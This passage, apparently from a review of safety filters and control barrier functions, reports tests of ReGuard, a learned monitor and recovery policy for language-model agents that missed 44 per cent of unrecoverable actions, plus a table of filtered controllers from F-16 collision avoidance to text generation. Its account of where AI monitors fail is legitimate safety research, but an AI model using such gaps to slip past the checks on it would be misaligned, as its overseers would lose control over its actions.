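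ReGuard's weak point was its monitor, which detected only 56 per cent of the actions that would leave the car in a state from which the recovery policy could not save it. The monitor overestimated the policy's ability to recover. In Simplex this error would be serious, because the system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed.

The researchers also compared ReGuard with a monitor that can only refuse. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but it did so by stopping the simulation, which cannot be done with a real car at speed. It did not make the car reach its goal in more runs.

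In a third test, the filter could only advise a driver, played by another language model. The advice cut the failure rate from 55 to 25 per cent with a cooperative driver, and from 68 to 57 per cent with a driver that listened only to urgent warnings. The adviser received the correct steering direction in its prompt, so the experiment mainly tested whether it could persuade the driver.

All three tests needed a simulator that could predict the results of the filter's actions. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for such agents have no reliable simulator. They also trained each filter for one fixed limit, so a different kind of limit would require a new filter.

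### The cases and their level of evidence

| Case | Function or rule | Controller it restrains | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Predicted recovery path and a switch, with no barrier inequality | Pilot | Regular service |
| Robotarium | Barriers on distance between robots | Code from outside users | Regular use in a laboratory |
| Lorry cab behind a braking car | Barrier on following distance, with a margin for disturbances | Cruise controller | Full-size vehicle with a recorded lead car |
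| Segway | Barrier fitted to a computed safe set | Controller told to lean too far | Laboratory hardware |
| Lane keeping on Khepera robots | Barriers on lane position and time gap | Speed and path controller | Laboratory hardware |
| Six-robot monitoring team | Barriers on battery charge and distance | Monitoring task | Laboratory hardware with simulated batteries |
| Quadrotor near a physical barrier | Barrier checked for every possible state | Path-following controller | Laboratory hardware |
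| Remote-operated arm | Energy tank | Operator and remote link | Laboratory hardware |
| Whole-arm filter on π0.5 | Barrier from Poisson's equation | VLA | Simulation and laboratory hardware |
| AEGIS and KNOWS on π0.5 | Barriers on obstacle distance | VLA | Simulation |
| Stepping stones | Two barriers on foot position, and a CLF | Walking controller | Simulation |
| Grid inverter | Barriers on current | Outer control loops | Simulation |
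| Spacecraft docking | Speed limit that depends on distance | Learned policy | Simulation |
| Language-model agents | Learned safety value and recovery policy | Language model | Simulation |
| Text generation | Learned safety value | Five language models | Software tests scored by the classifier that defined the margin |
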